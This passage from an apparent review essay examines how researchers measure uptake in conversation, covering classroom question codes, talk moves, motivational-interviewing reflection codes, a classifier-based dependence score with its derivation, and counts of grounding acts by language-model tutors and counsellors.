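### Questions that use an answer

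Martin Nystrand, who observed the *Odyssey* lessons with Adam Gamoran, coded uptake as a property of questions. A question has uptake if it incorporates something a student has said, as "Why make friends?" did. According to Kelly, Olney and colleagues' *Automatically Measuring Question Authenticity in Real-World Classrooms* (2018), an observer entered each question into a computer program during the lesson and could revise the codes later from a recording. Observers judged a question by the talk around it, so the same words could have uptake in one lesson and not in another.

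The measured rate of uptake depends heavily on the definition. Uptake occurred in 18% of the questions in Midwestern English lessons from 1987 to 1989, and in 32% in a five-state study about ten years later. Researchers then adopted a stricter definition, "authentic uptake", and found a rate of 7% in ordinary classes between 2001 and 2003, 19% in classes whose teachers had taken part in a training programme, and 7% again in lessons from 2013 to 2016. The studies sampled different kinds of classes, so the definition may not explain the whole drop.

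Kelly and colleagues also report coder agreement for authenticity (whether the teacher had a fixed answer in mind), but not for uptake. Two coders gave the same label to 78% of questions in the early lessons and 82% in the latest ones. Across whole lessons, their results correlated at 0.94 and 0.87. Disagreements about single questions partly cancel out over a lesson, so a code can be reliable enough to compare teachers but unreliable for any one question. It could likewise be unreliable for judging a single reply from a language model.

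TalkBank's *LIDO Coding*, a scheme for classroom discussion, uses the next turn to decide whether a teacher's question is a follow-up. In its example, Janice offers an idea about a story and the teacher asks, "How do we know that? What's the evidence?" The question counts as a follow-up to Janice if she answers it, but not if Martine gives exactly the same answer. This is easy to code, but it records who answers more than what the teacher did with Janice's idea. The label also covers new questions to the same student, so a question could receive it without using anything the student said.

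### Revoicing and talk moves

Teachers often reword a student's answer before doing anything else with it. O'Connor and Michaels (1993), in *Aligning academic task and participation status through revoicing*, argued that in such "revoicing" the teacher can also draw an inference from the student's words and credit it to the student, who can then accept or reject it. Revoicing in this sense is close to a formulation. Reply B ("It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them") would be an example if it came from a teacher who then waited for an answer.

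Later codes for "talk moves", the things teachers say to get students to explain their ideas, define revoicing by the teacher's words alone. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves* (2025) lists four moves from a collection of mathematics lessons called TalkMoves:

- Restating repeats a student's contribution verbatim.
- Revoicing rephrases a student's idea in academic language.
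- Pressing for accuracy asks for a precise or correct response.
- Pressing for reasoning asks the student to explain.

*Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse* (2021) reports high agreement between coders, with a kappa above 0.90 for every move in a set of 501 lesson transcripts. *Towards Actionable Pedagogical Feedback* (2025) reports that the collection has since grown to 567 lessons, and also describes 121 tutoring sessions with the same kind of labels.

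The definition of revoicing probably contributed to the high agreement. In the 2021 study, revoicing meant repeating what a student said "but adding on to it or changing the wording". A coder can see whether the wording has changed by comparing two sentences. Deciding whether the teacher has added anything takes more judgement, and this definition doesn't require it. Both B and a version that developed an idea the student had only half expressed would therefore count as revoicing.

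Annotators agreed less often on additions than on restatements in *Measuring Five Accountable Talk Moves to Improve Instruction at Scale* (2023), where they labelled 2,000 instructor utterances from small-group programming classes. They agreed 93% of the time on revoicing but only 81% on "adding on", the lowest figure for any of the five moves. If each annotator used the labels at their overall rates (11% for revoicing and 25% for adding on), kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.64 for revoicing and 0.49 for adding on.

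Pressing for reasoning avoids this difficulty because it asks the student to make the next contribution. It advances the discussion, but "Why do you think that?" fits almost any claim, so a listener could ask it without understanding the claim. Reply D ("When you write one from memory, which step goes first?") is more specific to what the student said, but a coder would give the two questions similar labels.

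Coding single moves has a more general problem. *From Moves to Sequences* summarises objections that Mercer raised in 2010, including that the same utterance can serve different purposes at the beginning and end of a lesson, and that it's unclear whether to label a question alone or together with its answer. The second objection also applies to B, since its value depends partly on whether the student corrects it.

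### Simple and complex reflections

Counselling researchers separate restating from building on by how much meaning a reply adds. Their best-known coding scheme is for motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor helps clients voice their own reasons for a change, such as drinking less. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, ask coders to listen to a random 20-minute segment of a session, count what the counsellor does, and give four overall scores, each out of five.

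A reflection is a statement in which the counsellor gives back something the client has just said. A simple reflection adds "little or no meaning (or emphasis)", while a complex one adds substantial meaning or emphasis. A summary of several client statements can be simple, but it is complex if the counsellor uses it to make a further point or set a direction. Coders who can't decide between the two must choose "simple".

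In one of the manual's examples, a client complains about a woman's third speeding ticket in three months. The insurance will go through the roof, they need the money for other things, and the client "could just kill her". The counsellor might reply:

- "You're furious about this." (simple)
- "This is the last straw for you." (complex)

The simple reflection names anger that the client has already made obvious, while the complex one implies that the client has put up with a lot and has reached a limit. The client could reject that ("No, I'm used to it by now"), so by Sacks's test the complex reflection commits the counsellor to more than the simple one does.

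However, neither reply uses much of the message. Both would also fit a client whose landlord had raised the rent for the third time. "Another ticket, and now the insurance will go up" is duller and would still be a simple reflection, but it depends more on what this client said. How much meaning a reply adds is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on the message.

The boundary is also hard to place in the manual's own examples. A client who smokes is "so tired" of being told what to do and adds, "No one understands how difficult this is for me." Moyers and colleagues code the reply "It's hard for people around you to get it" as complex, although it does little more than reword the client's second sentence. They also code the reply "You are angry and frustrated" as complex, but they code "You're furious about this", a reply to "I could just kill her", as simple. One could argue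 that "I could just kill her" expresses anger more openly than "I'm so tired" does, but a coder who wasn't sure would have to code both replies as simple.

Two counting rules matter for chatbots, whose replies are often long. Coders give only one reflection code to each uninterrupted stretch of the counsellor's talk, and they code the whole stretch as "complex" if any part of it is complex. A chatbot could restate a message for three sentences, add one inference, and get the same code as a counsellor who offered only the inference. Under the second, stricter rule, if a counsellor recalls something the client said merely to introduce a question, only the question counts, because Moyers and colleagues don't want to give credit for a reflection that just cues the topic. But if the counsellor stops after the reminder and the client says "Right", the reminder counts as a simple reflection.

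Moyers and colleagues suggest that complex reflections should make up at least 40% of a counsellor's reflections for "fair" practice and 50% for "good" practice. They say these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack supporting data. The counsellors in *Motivational interviewing for weight management among college students during COVID-19* averaged 47.5%, so the thresholds are within reach of people trained in the method. The default rule lowers the percentage and the rule about long turns raises it, so a chatbot's percentage may not be comparable with a human counsellor's if the chatbot writes much longer turns.

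### Where the replies fall

The table shows how the codes would probably classify replies to the student who keeps forgetting proofs. It includes one further reply, which rewords the question about writing from memory as a statement.

| Reply | Nystrand's question code | Talk move | Counselling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Restates the message | None, as it isn't a question | Revoicing | Simple reflection |
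| C. "Close the book and write one out" | None, as it isn't a question | None of the four | Persuade |
| D. "Which step goes first?" | Uptake | Pressing for accuracy | Question |
| "You never write them from memory." | None, as it isn't a question | Revoicing | Complex reflection |

The counselling code makes the most useful distinction here, because it separates B from a statement that adds an interpretation of "doing them". But the distinction disappears if the speaker phrases that interpretation as a question. Moyers and colleagues code "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a complex reflection, and the same idea beginning "Are you having" as a question. "So you never write them from memory?" would therefore get no credit for adding meaning, even though by asking, the speaker invites the correction that makes the reply valuable.

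Reply C fares worst, although it shows clear uptake. It would be coded "Persuade", which applies when a counsellor gives advice or solutions without the client's permission and is one of only two codes for conduct that goes against the method. The ten generic tips in reply E would get the same code. This makes sense in counselling, where clients are supposed to find their own way to change, but it means the code can't serve as a general measure of uptake. A user who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet usually wants the solution. Moyers and colleagues themselves warn that the code is of limited value when there is no specific behaviour to change.

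### Wrong guesses and useful repetitions

A complex reflection can be wrong. In another of the manual's examples, a client who keeps failing at a diet says, "I never realized it would be so hard." The counsellor suggests that the client might not have tried to lose weight if they had known. The client answers, "No, I have to do this." Moyers and colleagues still code the guess as complex.

The wrong guess helped by giving the client something definite to reject, and the client answered with a stronger commitment than anything they had said before. The counsellor then took up the correction by saying that the client would even give up brownies if necessary. But a less confident client might have let the guess pass, and it would have received the same code. Accuracy affects only the overall empathy score, which is low when a counsellor's reflections often misinterpret the client.

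Simple reflections can also be the better choice. In another example, a client doesn't feel ready for daily blood sugar checks but offers to do one about once a week. Moyers and colleagues give two possible replies:

- "One change you're considering is checking weekly." (simple)
- "It's really hard to get that test in every day." (complex)

The simple reflection earns the counsellor credit for encouraging change, while the complex one loses credit for dwelling on the reason against change. The simple reflection adds no new idea, but it selects the half of the message that the client could act on. If the conversation then turns to which day would suit the client, the client's offer has shaped what followed, which is uptake. The simple reflection would still count against the counsellor in a tally of complex reflections.

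One of the manual's overall scores, Partnership, comes closer to measuring this. A counsellor gets four out of five if the client's contributions "impact the session in ways that they otherwise would not", which is very close to the definition of uptake as dependence. But coders give one score to the whole segment, so it doesn't show which replies made the difference.

### Language models as counsellors

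*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compares human therapists with the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. It defines ten kinds of therapeutic move, and the difference between two of them resembles the one between simple and complex reflections. "Shared understanding" covers reflecting, paraphrasing and validating without a new explanatory claim, as in "You felt trapped and overwhelmed, and then you shut down." "Interpret" covers the therapist's own hypotheses, as in "I wonder if withdrawing protects you from the rejection you expect."

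Five licensed psychologists labelled 2,620 therapist turns, some from real sessions and some written by Claude. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected statistic like kappa), was 0.652 for shared understanding and 0.454 for interpretation. Interpretations were rare, which may explain some of the gap, since rare labels tend to lower alpha. But rarity doesn't explain why annotators of the programming classes agreed less about adding on than about revoicing, because adding on was the more common move there. Coders in both fields seem to find restatements easier to recognise than additions.

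The psychologists also agreed with each other less about the model's turns than about the human therapists'. Average agreement between pairs was 0.627 on the real sessions and 0.522 on sessions Claude led without special help.

To compare the models with therapists, Baldo and colleagues gave each model the beginning of a real session and had it write the therapist's next turn. They repeated this throughout the session, always continuing from what the human therapist had actually said. They also ran 40 simulated sessions for each model, with another language model as the patient. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other, labelled the results. A turn could have more than one label, and the figures for models are averages of the three:

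| Share of therapist turns | Questions for information | Shared understanding | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human therapists | 27.4% | 56.6% | 3.4% |
| Models continuing real sessions | 64.4% | 18.2% | 1.6% |
| Models leading simulated sessions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 14.3% |

The human therapists restated or validated in more than half of their turns and interpreted in very few. The sessions came mostly from cognitive and behavioural therapy, so the figures don't describe motivational interviewing. The categories also differ. "This is the last straw for you" adds enough to count as a complex reflection but would probably still be coded as shared understanding. The share of counsellors' reflections that build on their clients' words can therefore be nearly half or almost none, depending on what a study counts as an addition.

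The models' preference for questions may come partly from their instructions. Baldo and colleagues told the models to do only one thing per turn, to write at most two sentences and not to echo the patient's phrases. The prompt also said that a single question was a valid turn. The human therapists had no such limits. The instructions can't explain the whole difference, though, because the models had the same instructions in the simulated sessions and reflected much more often there.

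A high share of questions also doesn't show whether the models took up what patients said. A question can depend closely on the last answer, as D does, but the label doesn't record this. Baldo and colleagues found many cases in which a model kept probing a topic after the patient had given enough detail to move on, whereas the human therapist turned to something the patient could do. The model's questions in those cases may have sounded attentive, but they failed to take up what the patient had said.

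The models' choice of moves was also easy to change. When Baldo and colleagues gave the models the ten moves as tools and made them select one before writing each turn, shared understanding in the real sessions rose from 18.2% to 36.4% of turns, and interpretation rose from 1.6% to 4.3%. Human counsellors can also learn to produce reflections, but new instructions can change a model's moves within a single session. A high share of complex reflections therefore shows that a model can follow the form. To test whether a reflection took up what this client said, a coder could check if it would have suited a different client equally well.

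Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, argue that the percentage of complex reflections is an incomplete measure because a counsellor's timing and content matter too. They tested three GPT-5.2 counsellors for people who smoke. One had instructions to confront and persuade, another to use motivational interviewing, and the third to use motivational interviewing with extra guidance during the session. Each counsellor talked to 83 versions of a simulated client, which also ran on GPT-5.2 and were based on real smokers.

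Zhu and colleagues judged counsellors partly by what a simulated client went on to say. The client at first withholds its reasons for and against quitting, and reveals at most one new item per turn, when the counsellor asks for that kind of item at a suitable stage. A counsellor who asks for three or more kinds at once gets nothing new. The measures include whether the counsellor has drawn out at least one reason on each side and whether the client's recent talk favours change. Zhu and colleagues found that this client separated good counselling from bad better than an ordinary simulated client, which knows its whole profile from the start and has no such disclosure rules.

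This is better evidence than the form of a reflection, but the third counsellor had an advantage because its guidance drew on the same signals that controlled the client. The client's rules also depend on what the counsellor asks for, how the counsellor behaves and what the client has already revealed. They don't seem to require questions to build on the client's previous answer, so a counsellor might collect the reasons one by one without taking up any of them.

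## Can uptake be computed from the words of two turns?

Coding uptake by hand is slow. Demszky and colleagues took six months to develop and complete their ratings of classroom exchanges, so they also looked for a score that a program could compute from a student's message and the teacher's reply. Researchers have since applied that score to language-model tutors.

The exchanges came from fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons in New England, recorded between 2010 and 2013. Thirteen experts rated them, with three rating each exchange. They gave a high rating to a teacher who asked "Why did we take away 10?" after a student explained a subtraction, a middling rating to one who replied "You got it. That's a good thought", and a low rating to one who called on another student. The raters agreed only modestly. Demszky and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each exchange and judged every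 candidate score by its rank correlation with that average.

### Counting repeated words

The best simple measure was the share of the student's words that the teacher's reply repeats, leaving out very common words and treating forms like "add" and "added" as the same. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.523. Measures that compare the two utterances' embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning, did worse. The best of these reached 0.448, and Sentence-BERT reached 0.390.

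Measures that penalised teachers for adding words also did worse (0.440 and 0.450), so the amount a teacher added seems to have mattered little to the raters. Teachers often repeat an answer before asking about it. One highly rated teacher repeated "There's not enough seeds" and then asked how the student could tell that an answer didn't make sense. Repetition can therefore accompany uptake in a classroom without being enough to count as uptake.

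For the student who keeps forgetting proofs, counting repeated words scores an echo above a reply that builds on the message. Without the common words, nine words of the student's message remain: revise, every, night, keep, forgetting, proofs, think, read and instead. Reply B ("It sounds like you revise nightly but the proofs don't stick because you only read them") repeats four of them, counting "nightly" as a form of "night", so it scores 4/9, or 0.44. A word-for-word echo scores 1. Reply C ("So tonight, close the book and write one out") scores 0, the same as "I see, that makes sense", although it builds on the word "doing", which the standard list of common words removes.

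Adding words to a reply can also raise this score but never lower it, so a chatbot that writes several paragraphs about revision will probably outscore a tutor who writes one good sentence.

### Telling the real reply from a random one

Demszky and colleagues wanted a score that would also credit replies that repeat little. They defined uptake as dependence and turned it into a guessing task: given the student's message, how easily could someone tell the reply that really followed from one picked at random? If nobody could tell them apart, they argue, there can be no uptake. The method has four steps:

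1. Collect messages together with the replies that really followed them. Demszky and colleagues used 259,000 such pairs from maths lessons, online tutoring and telephone calls.
2. Pair each message with replies picked at random from the same source.
3. Train a classifier to give each pair a number *f* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the reply is the real one. They used BERT, an early language model.
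4. Combine the value of *f* for the real reply with its values for random replies:

score = ½[log *f*(real) + mean log(1 − *f*(random))] + log 2

The formula comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let *P* be the distribution of replies to this message, *Q* the distribution of replies in general, and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 their average. Then:

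JSD = ½[mean log(*P*/*M*) over real replies + mean log(*Q*/*M*) over random replies]

If real and random replies are equally common, the best possible classifier outputs *f* = *P*/(*P* + *Q*). This makes *P*/*M* equal to 2*f* and *Q*/*M* equal to 2(1 − *f*). Taking the 2s out of the logarithms leaves:

JSD = ½[mean log *f*(real) + mean log(1 − *f*(random))] + log 2

Any classifier other than the optimal one gives a smaller value, so a trained classifier gives a lower bound on the true divergence. The score for a single exchange uses its one real reply instead of the average over real replies.

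Suppose the classifier gives the real reply 0.9 and every random reply 0.2. With natural logarithms, the score is ½(log 0.9 + log 0.8) + log 2 = ½(−0.105 − 0.223) + 0.693 ≈ 0.53. A classifier that can't distinguish real replies from random ones gives every reply 0.5, and the score is 0. The maximum score is log 2, about 0.69.

The formulas in the published paper put a minus sign in front of the half, so the same example comes to about 0.86, which is above the maximum, and pure guessing comes to 1.39. The minus sign must be a mistake, because the paper also describes training the classifier to make the score as large as possible. The mistake doesn't affect the results, because Demszky and colleagues used *f*(real) as their score instead of the full formula.

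That shortcut keeps the formula's ranking of the possible replies to any one message, but it can change how replies to different messages rank against each other. If a message is so bland that random replies get an *f* of 0.45 instead of 0.2, a real reply can still have an *f* of 0.9, but its score under the formula drops from 0.53 to 0.34. The classifier was also trained on three random replies for each real one. Unless the examples were reweighted, a classifier that had learnt nothing would output about 0.25 instead of 0.5, so anyone who puts *f* into the formula needs to correct for this.

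### What the score predicted

The classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.540 with the ratings, compared with 0.523 for a score based on repeated words. Demszky and colleagues call this small difference significant based on a t-test over 1,000 resamples of the data, but such a test can make almost any difference significant with enough resamples.

The classifier's gain over word overlap was clearer for prompts to elaborate, such as "What does it mean?". Demszky and colleagues examined 67 exchanges on which one measure was much more accurate than the other, and the odds of finding such a prompt were 4.25 times as high where the classifier did better. They found no significant difference for answers, reformulations or completed sentences. On the telephone calls, where they could use the Switchboard tags, the classifier gave all of these higher scores than word overlap did, and acknowledgements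 too.

In one exchange, a student says "you put a one instead of a two", and the teacher admits the mistake, thanks the student and says "let's bring it down". The raters recognised this as uptake, but both measures ranked it in the bottom quarter. As in reply C, the teacher acts on the message but repeats almost none of its words.

Demszky and colleagues also tested whether the measures predict how well teaching goes. The figures below show how many standard deviations the outcome rises when the measure rises by one standard deviation:

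| Setting | Outcome | Classifier | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths lessons (about 1,600) | Use of students' contributions | 0.101 | 0.113 |
| Maths lessons (about 1,600) | Quality of instruction | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Simulated classroom (338 sessions) | Quality of feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| One-to-one text tutoring (4,604 sessions) | Student satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| One-to-one text tutoring (4,604 sessions) | Manager's rating of the tutor | 0.063 | 0.021 |

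All the figures are significant except the two for repeated words in text tutoring. Demszky and colleagues suggest that repeating an answer aloud makes sure a whole class has heard it, whereas a student who types a message can assume that the tutor has read it. Text tutoring is the setting most like a conversation with a chatbot.

The classifier's advantage in tutoring may not come entirely from uptake. The sessions in which it predicted satisfaction better than word overlap did had more questions from the tutor, but also more exclamation marks, which Demszky and colleagues treat as a rough sign of approval. Students may have been satisfied partly because they were encouraged. The associations are also small, and nobody assigned tutors to use more or less uptake, so better tutors may do more of everything students like.

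### Why an echo scores well

A measure of dependence can't show that a reply only restates the user's message, because an echo depends completely on the message it repeats. Suppose a tutor typed the student's message back. Hardly any random reply would mention revising every night and forgetting proofs, so the echo would be easy to tell apart from random replies. If the classifier gave the echo 0.99, reply C 0.9 and random replies 0.2 (invented values), the echo would score 0.58 and C 0.53.

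A classifier trained to identify the real next message may not learn to mark down echoes, even though people seldom repeat a whole message. *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* (Whang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of classifiers trained on technical-support chats to tell the real next message from random ones. Choosing among ten candidates, BERT picked the real message 82.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced one wrong candidate with a sentence copied from earlier in the same chat, and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 19.9%. The copied sentence must therefore have beaten the real reply in at least 62% of cases. Extra training on support chats beforehand barely helped (20.3%).

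These models are old, and the copied sentence could come from anywhere in the earlier chat, not just the latest message. But Demszky and colleagues also used BERT and the task of spotting the real reply, so their score probably has the same weakness. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) describe the same reliance on similar content and add misleadingly similar replies to the training data as wrong answers. To do this for uptake, someone would first have to decide which restatements are bare. The teacher who wrote John's points on the board also restated them, but doing so changed the discussion.

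Comparing a reply with random ones also makes the test too easy for replies that only share the message's topic. Ten generic revision tips would be easy to tell apart from replies about fractions or a caller's holiday. The earlier check for dependence, which changes a detail of the message and tests whether the reply still fits, is stricter and would detect that the tips are generic.

### The score applied to model tutors

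Some researchers have used the score to describe collections of tutoring dialogues. *MathDial* (2023), a collection in which human tutors help a simulated student, treats it as a measure of how coherent the tutor's turn is with the student's. Coherence is a weaker claim than uptake, and the way the score works supports it better. *Developing a Tutoring Dialog Dataset to Optimize LLMs for Educational Use* (2024) used a version of BERT retrained on tutoring data to score an artificial tutor's turns.

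*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the human tutors in MathDial with MWPTutor, a tutor built on GPT-4, on 210 maths word problems. Both taught simulated students. Annotators recruited for their teaching experience read the first five turns of each pair of conversations, without knowing that any of the tutors were programs, and chose the more engaging conversation. MWPTutor's uptake scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher than the human tutors'. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues considered their definition of engagement similar to uptake, but the difference in uptake scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the annotators' choices.

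Part of the explanation is that the annotators often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.22), which limits how well any score could match them. The way MWPTutor begins a conversation may matter more. If the first steps of the student's solution are right, it says so and continues from there. Otherwise it ignores the solution and starts over. The annotators found it more engaging than the human tutors in the first case and less engaging in the second. The uptake calculation left out each tutor's opening turn because no student turn came before it, but that turn is where MWPTutor most plainly used or ignored the student's work.

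*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) measures the opposite direction, the student's uptake of what the tutor said, by prompting GPT-5-mini to score each turn. Two people who checked whole chats agreed with GPT-5-mini's scores in 57.5% of cases on one set of dialogues and 76.8% on another.

### Measuring what a reply adds

An obvious remedy for echoes is to count what is new in a reply. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StoryMI*, do this for simulated motivational interviews, in which language models play both counsellor and client. They wanted to automate the distinction between simple and complex reflections. For each reflection, their program computes its similarity to the client's utterance, using embeddings, and its "information gain", the share of its content words that aren't close in meaning to any word the client used. It then takes the first class that fits:

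| Class | Similarity | Information gain | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Above 0.9 | Below 0.15 | Simple |
| Rephrase | Above 0.75 | Below 0.35 | Simple |
| Paraphrase | Above 0.5 | Below 0.6 | Complex |
| Summary | Anything else | Anything else | Complex |

The last class, complex summary, is a catch-all. If a counsellor model made a remark about the weather and labelled it a reflection, the remark would count as a complex summary, because its similarity would be low and all its words would be new.

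The program also counts words from stock phrases as new. In one worked example, a client says "I feel so tired" and the counsellor replies, "It sounds like you are exhausted." The program treats "exhausted" as too close to "tired" to be new, but it counts "sound", so half of the reply's content words are new. Meng and colleagues assume a similarity of 0.70, and the table then classifies the reply as a complex reflection, although it adds almost nothing to what the client said.

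Reply B falls near the boundary between rephrase and complex. Its content words are "sound", "revise", "nightly", "proof", "stick" and "read". If only "sound" and "stick" are new, the information gain is 2/6, or 0.33, and B counts as a rephrase as long as its similarity is above 0.75. If the program also treats "nightly" as different from "night", the gain rises to 0.5 and B counts as complex.

Meng and colleagues tested six models, and all of them passed the recommended threshold of 50% complex reflections, ranging from 58.0% to 99.0%. But human experts gave the highest empathy ratings to the two models with the lowest percentages, Phi-4 and LLaMA 3.1. Those two also asked far more open questions, which may explain the ratings, but six models are too few to be sure.

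One session shows that a reply can use new words without taking up what the client said. A client describes a plan to breathe slowly and say "I'm here". The counsellor, GPT-5-Nano, answers, "That sounds like a solid plan you're choosing." The client repeats the plan, and the counsellor calls it "a clear, doable step", then "a solid, doable first step". Almost none of these words come from the client, so the formula would probably class the replies as complex, even though they would suit any client with any plan. The human rating for depth was 2 out of 5, while a model judge gave the session 4.

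Novelty scores are therefore too high for stock approval, and dependence scores are too high for echoes. Requiring a reply to score well on both would rule out the extreme cases, but it would also penalise a well-chosen repetition such as "Instead of doing them?". It still wouldn't show whether the new material was right or made any difference to the conversation.

### Looking past the reply

Other measures take in more than two turns. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, wanted to find out whose ideas a group takes up. They compare each turn with what other people say in the next four turns, again using embeddings, and subtract its average similarity to random turns by other people elsewhere in the same conversation:

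idea uptake = similarity to the turns that follow − similarity to random turns

If an idea has a similarity of 0.60 to the turns that follow it and 0.50 to random turns from the rest of the conversation, its uptake score is 0.10. The subtraction corrects for shared topics, because the random turns are about the same task. A second score counts endorsements such as "good idea" in the next three turns and gives less weight to later ones.

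Choi and Nixon tested both scores on conversations among three imaginary students. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and was told to make two of the students ignore the third's ideas. Neither score clearly picked out the ignored student. The other two often repeated an idea to dismiss it ("Idea A doesn't matter"), which made their turns similar to it, and they said "yeah" so often that everyone seemed to have support. The test was arguably unfair to the first score, since a reasoned rejection does build on the idea it rejects. But similarity can't distinguish between acceptance, rejection with reasons and rejection without them.

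In real chats between two people and GPT-4o, the people's ideas averaged 0.11 for uptake and 0.84 for endorsement, while the model's averaged 0.05 and 0.25. Choi and Nixon note that the model often endorsed what people said, but people rarely endorsed what the model said. The people's high endorsement scores may therefore reflect the model's polite style more than their influence on the group. If GPT-4o also tended to restate their ideas before answering, this would have raised their uptake scores too.

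A talkative partner can distort such measures in another way. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), 78 learners of German looked for differences between two pictures, once with a classmate and once with an OpenAI voice model. The researchers counted uptake when a learner first used a word or grammatical construction that the partner had already used. Learners picked up 16.2% of the new words their classmates introduced and 9.3% of the model's, but the model introduced more than twice as many new words. Once the researchers allowed for this and for how much the learners said, the difference was no longer significant.

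With grammar, by contrast, learners reused more constructions from the model's recent speech than from a classmate's, even when the researchers compared equal amounts of input. Scheinberg and colleagues think the model's complete, regular sentences may be easier to copy than a classmate's fragments. But learners can take up a partner's language without taking up the content. A learner can borrow the partner's word for "carpet" and the right ending for it without responding to anything the partner said about the carpet. The learner may also have known the word already and used it because there was a carpet in the picture.

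In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) measure uptake from human labels instead of comparing words. They recorded small groups discussing chess puzzles in a text chat, and human annotators labelled the function of each of the 7,667 messages. Certain messages count as receiving uptake if someone else sends a suitable kind of response within the next three messages. For example, a request for reasons counts if someone else gives reasons, and a reason counts if someone else agrees.

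The method doesn't check whether the two messages are about the same thing. If one player asks why move 4 is good and another explains why they like move 2, the request counts as taken up. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the results as patterns of messages occurring close together, and don't claim that one message prompted the other. The method also counts agreement as uptake, though a person who says "okay" may only be claiming to understand. In the discussions where a group chose a better move than any member had started with (19 of 162 possible cases), messages of agreement were less common than in the others.

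The chess study also has evidence that doesn't depend on wording, because each player chose a move before and after the discussion. In 52 of the 321 puzzle discussions, the best move began as a minority's choice and ended as the group's most common one. Some players may have found the move themselves, but this change is better evidence of uptake than a "yeah" in the next three messages. In another 60 discussions, the group moved away from the best move, which at least one member had chosen at the start. That could also be uptake, if other members argued persuasively for a worse move.

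## What do counts of grounding acts show about language models?

Researchers can count how often a speaker does something to establish understanding, such as asking what the other person meant or saying "I see". Several studies have used such counts to compare language models with people, with labels adapted from Traum's grounding acts and similar schemes. The counts are easier to interpret than a similarity score computed from the words of two turns, because each refers to a recognisable kind of turn. But a model can ask a question and then ignore the answer, so researchers also need to check what the model does next.

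### Replacing a person's turn with a model's

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted clarification questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. They suggest telling the two kinds of question apart by putting "OK" in front. If the result sounds natural, as in "OK, are you happy about the new position?", the question is probably a follow-up, and if it sounds awkward, as in "OK, do you mean the new position?", it is probably a clarification.

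They took 100 online conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then restored the person's own message and went on to the next turn, so the model and the person always responded to the same context. GPT-4 labelled the acts. Each cell below gives the share of turns for people, then for GPT-3.5:

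| Conversations | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Charity appeals | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues' best-known result is that GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. The nine reductions in the table average about 73%, but they vary widely. GPT-3.5 asked nearly as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did, and the human persuaders almost never asked for clarification themselves.

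The figures for acknowledgements depend on a strict rule that counted a turn only if acknowledging was its sole purpose. In one example, someone is sad because their friends are upset about their new job. GPT-3.5 replies that it can understand why that would make them feel down, then offers reassurance. Because of the reassurance, the reply doesn't count as an acknowledgement. A person may send just "I see", but a model that writes a paragraph every time will almost never produce a message that only acknowledges. The gap between 12.9% and 1.1% therefore partly reflects how people and models divide up their messages, and GPT-3.5 may have acknowledged people far more often than was counted.

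The rule also favours the wrong replies to the student who keeps forgetting proofs. "I see, that makes sense" would count as an acknowledgement. Reply B, the paraphrase, would probably count too, because Shaikh and colleagues treat paraphrasing as a kind of clarification. Reply C, which tells the student to close the book and write a proof out, would not count, even though it takes up the student's diagnosis.

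Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model used each act at the same points as the person, calculating kappa as if the two were coders. The nine values ranged from 0 to 0.26. People didn't agree closely with each other either, averaging a kappa of about 0.38 on the emotional-support conversations, so there is often no single right moment for a question. GPT-3.5 still did much worse on those conversations, with 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifications.

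To find out where the gap comes from, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in the two usual stages, first on example answers (instruction tuning) and then on pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference training). More instruction tuning made no measurable difference to the model's agreement with people, but more preference training lowered it for all three acts. The preference data may explain part of this, since 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

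Preference training made Mistral use some acts less and others more. Follow-ups fell from 20.0% of turns to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. The total therefore rose, even though agreement fell. In a separate set of Llama models, preference training reduced both the total and agreement, so the loss of agreement is the more consistent finding.

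Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions and acknowledge feelings had a mixed effect. Its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, far above the human rate of 27.9%. Its agreement with people on when to ask them also doubled, from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between people. The model was therefore asking too often but at better moments, although Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement in agreement minimal. The rate of clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, and agreement on when to ask them was slightly worse than chance.

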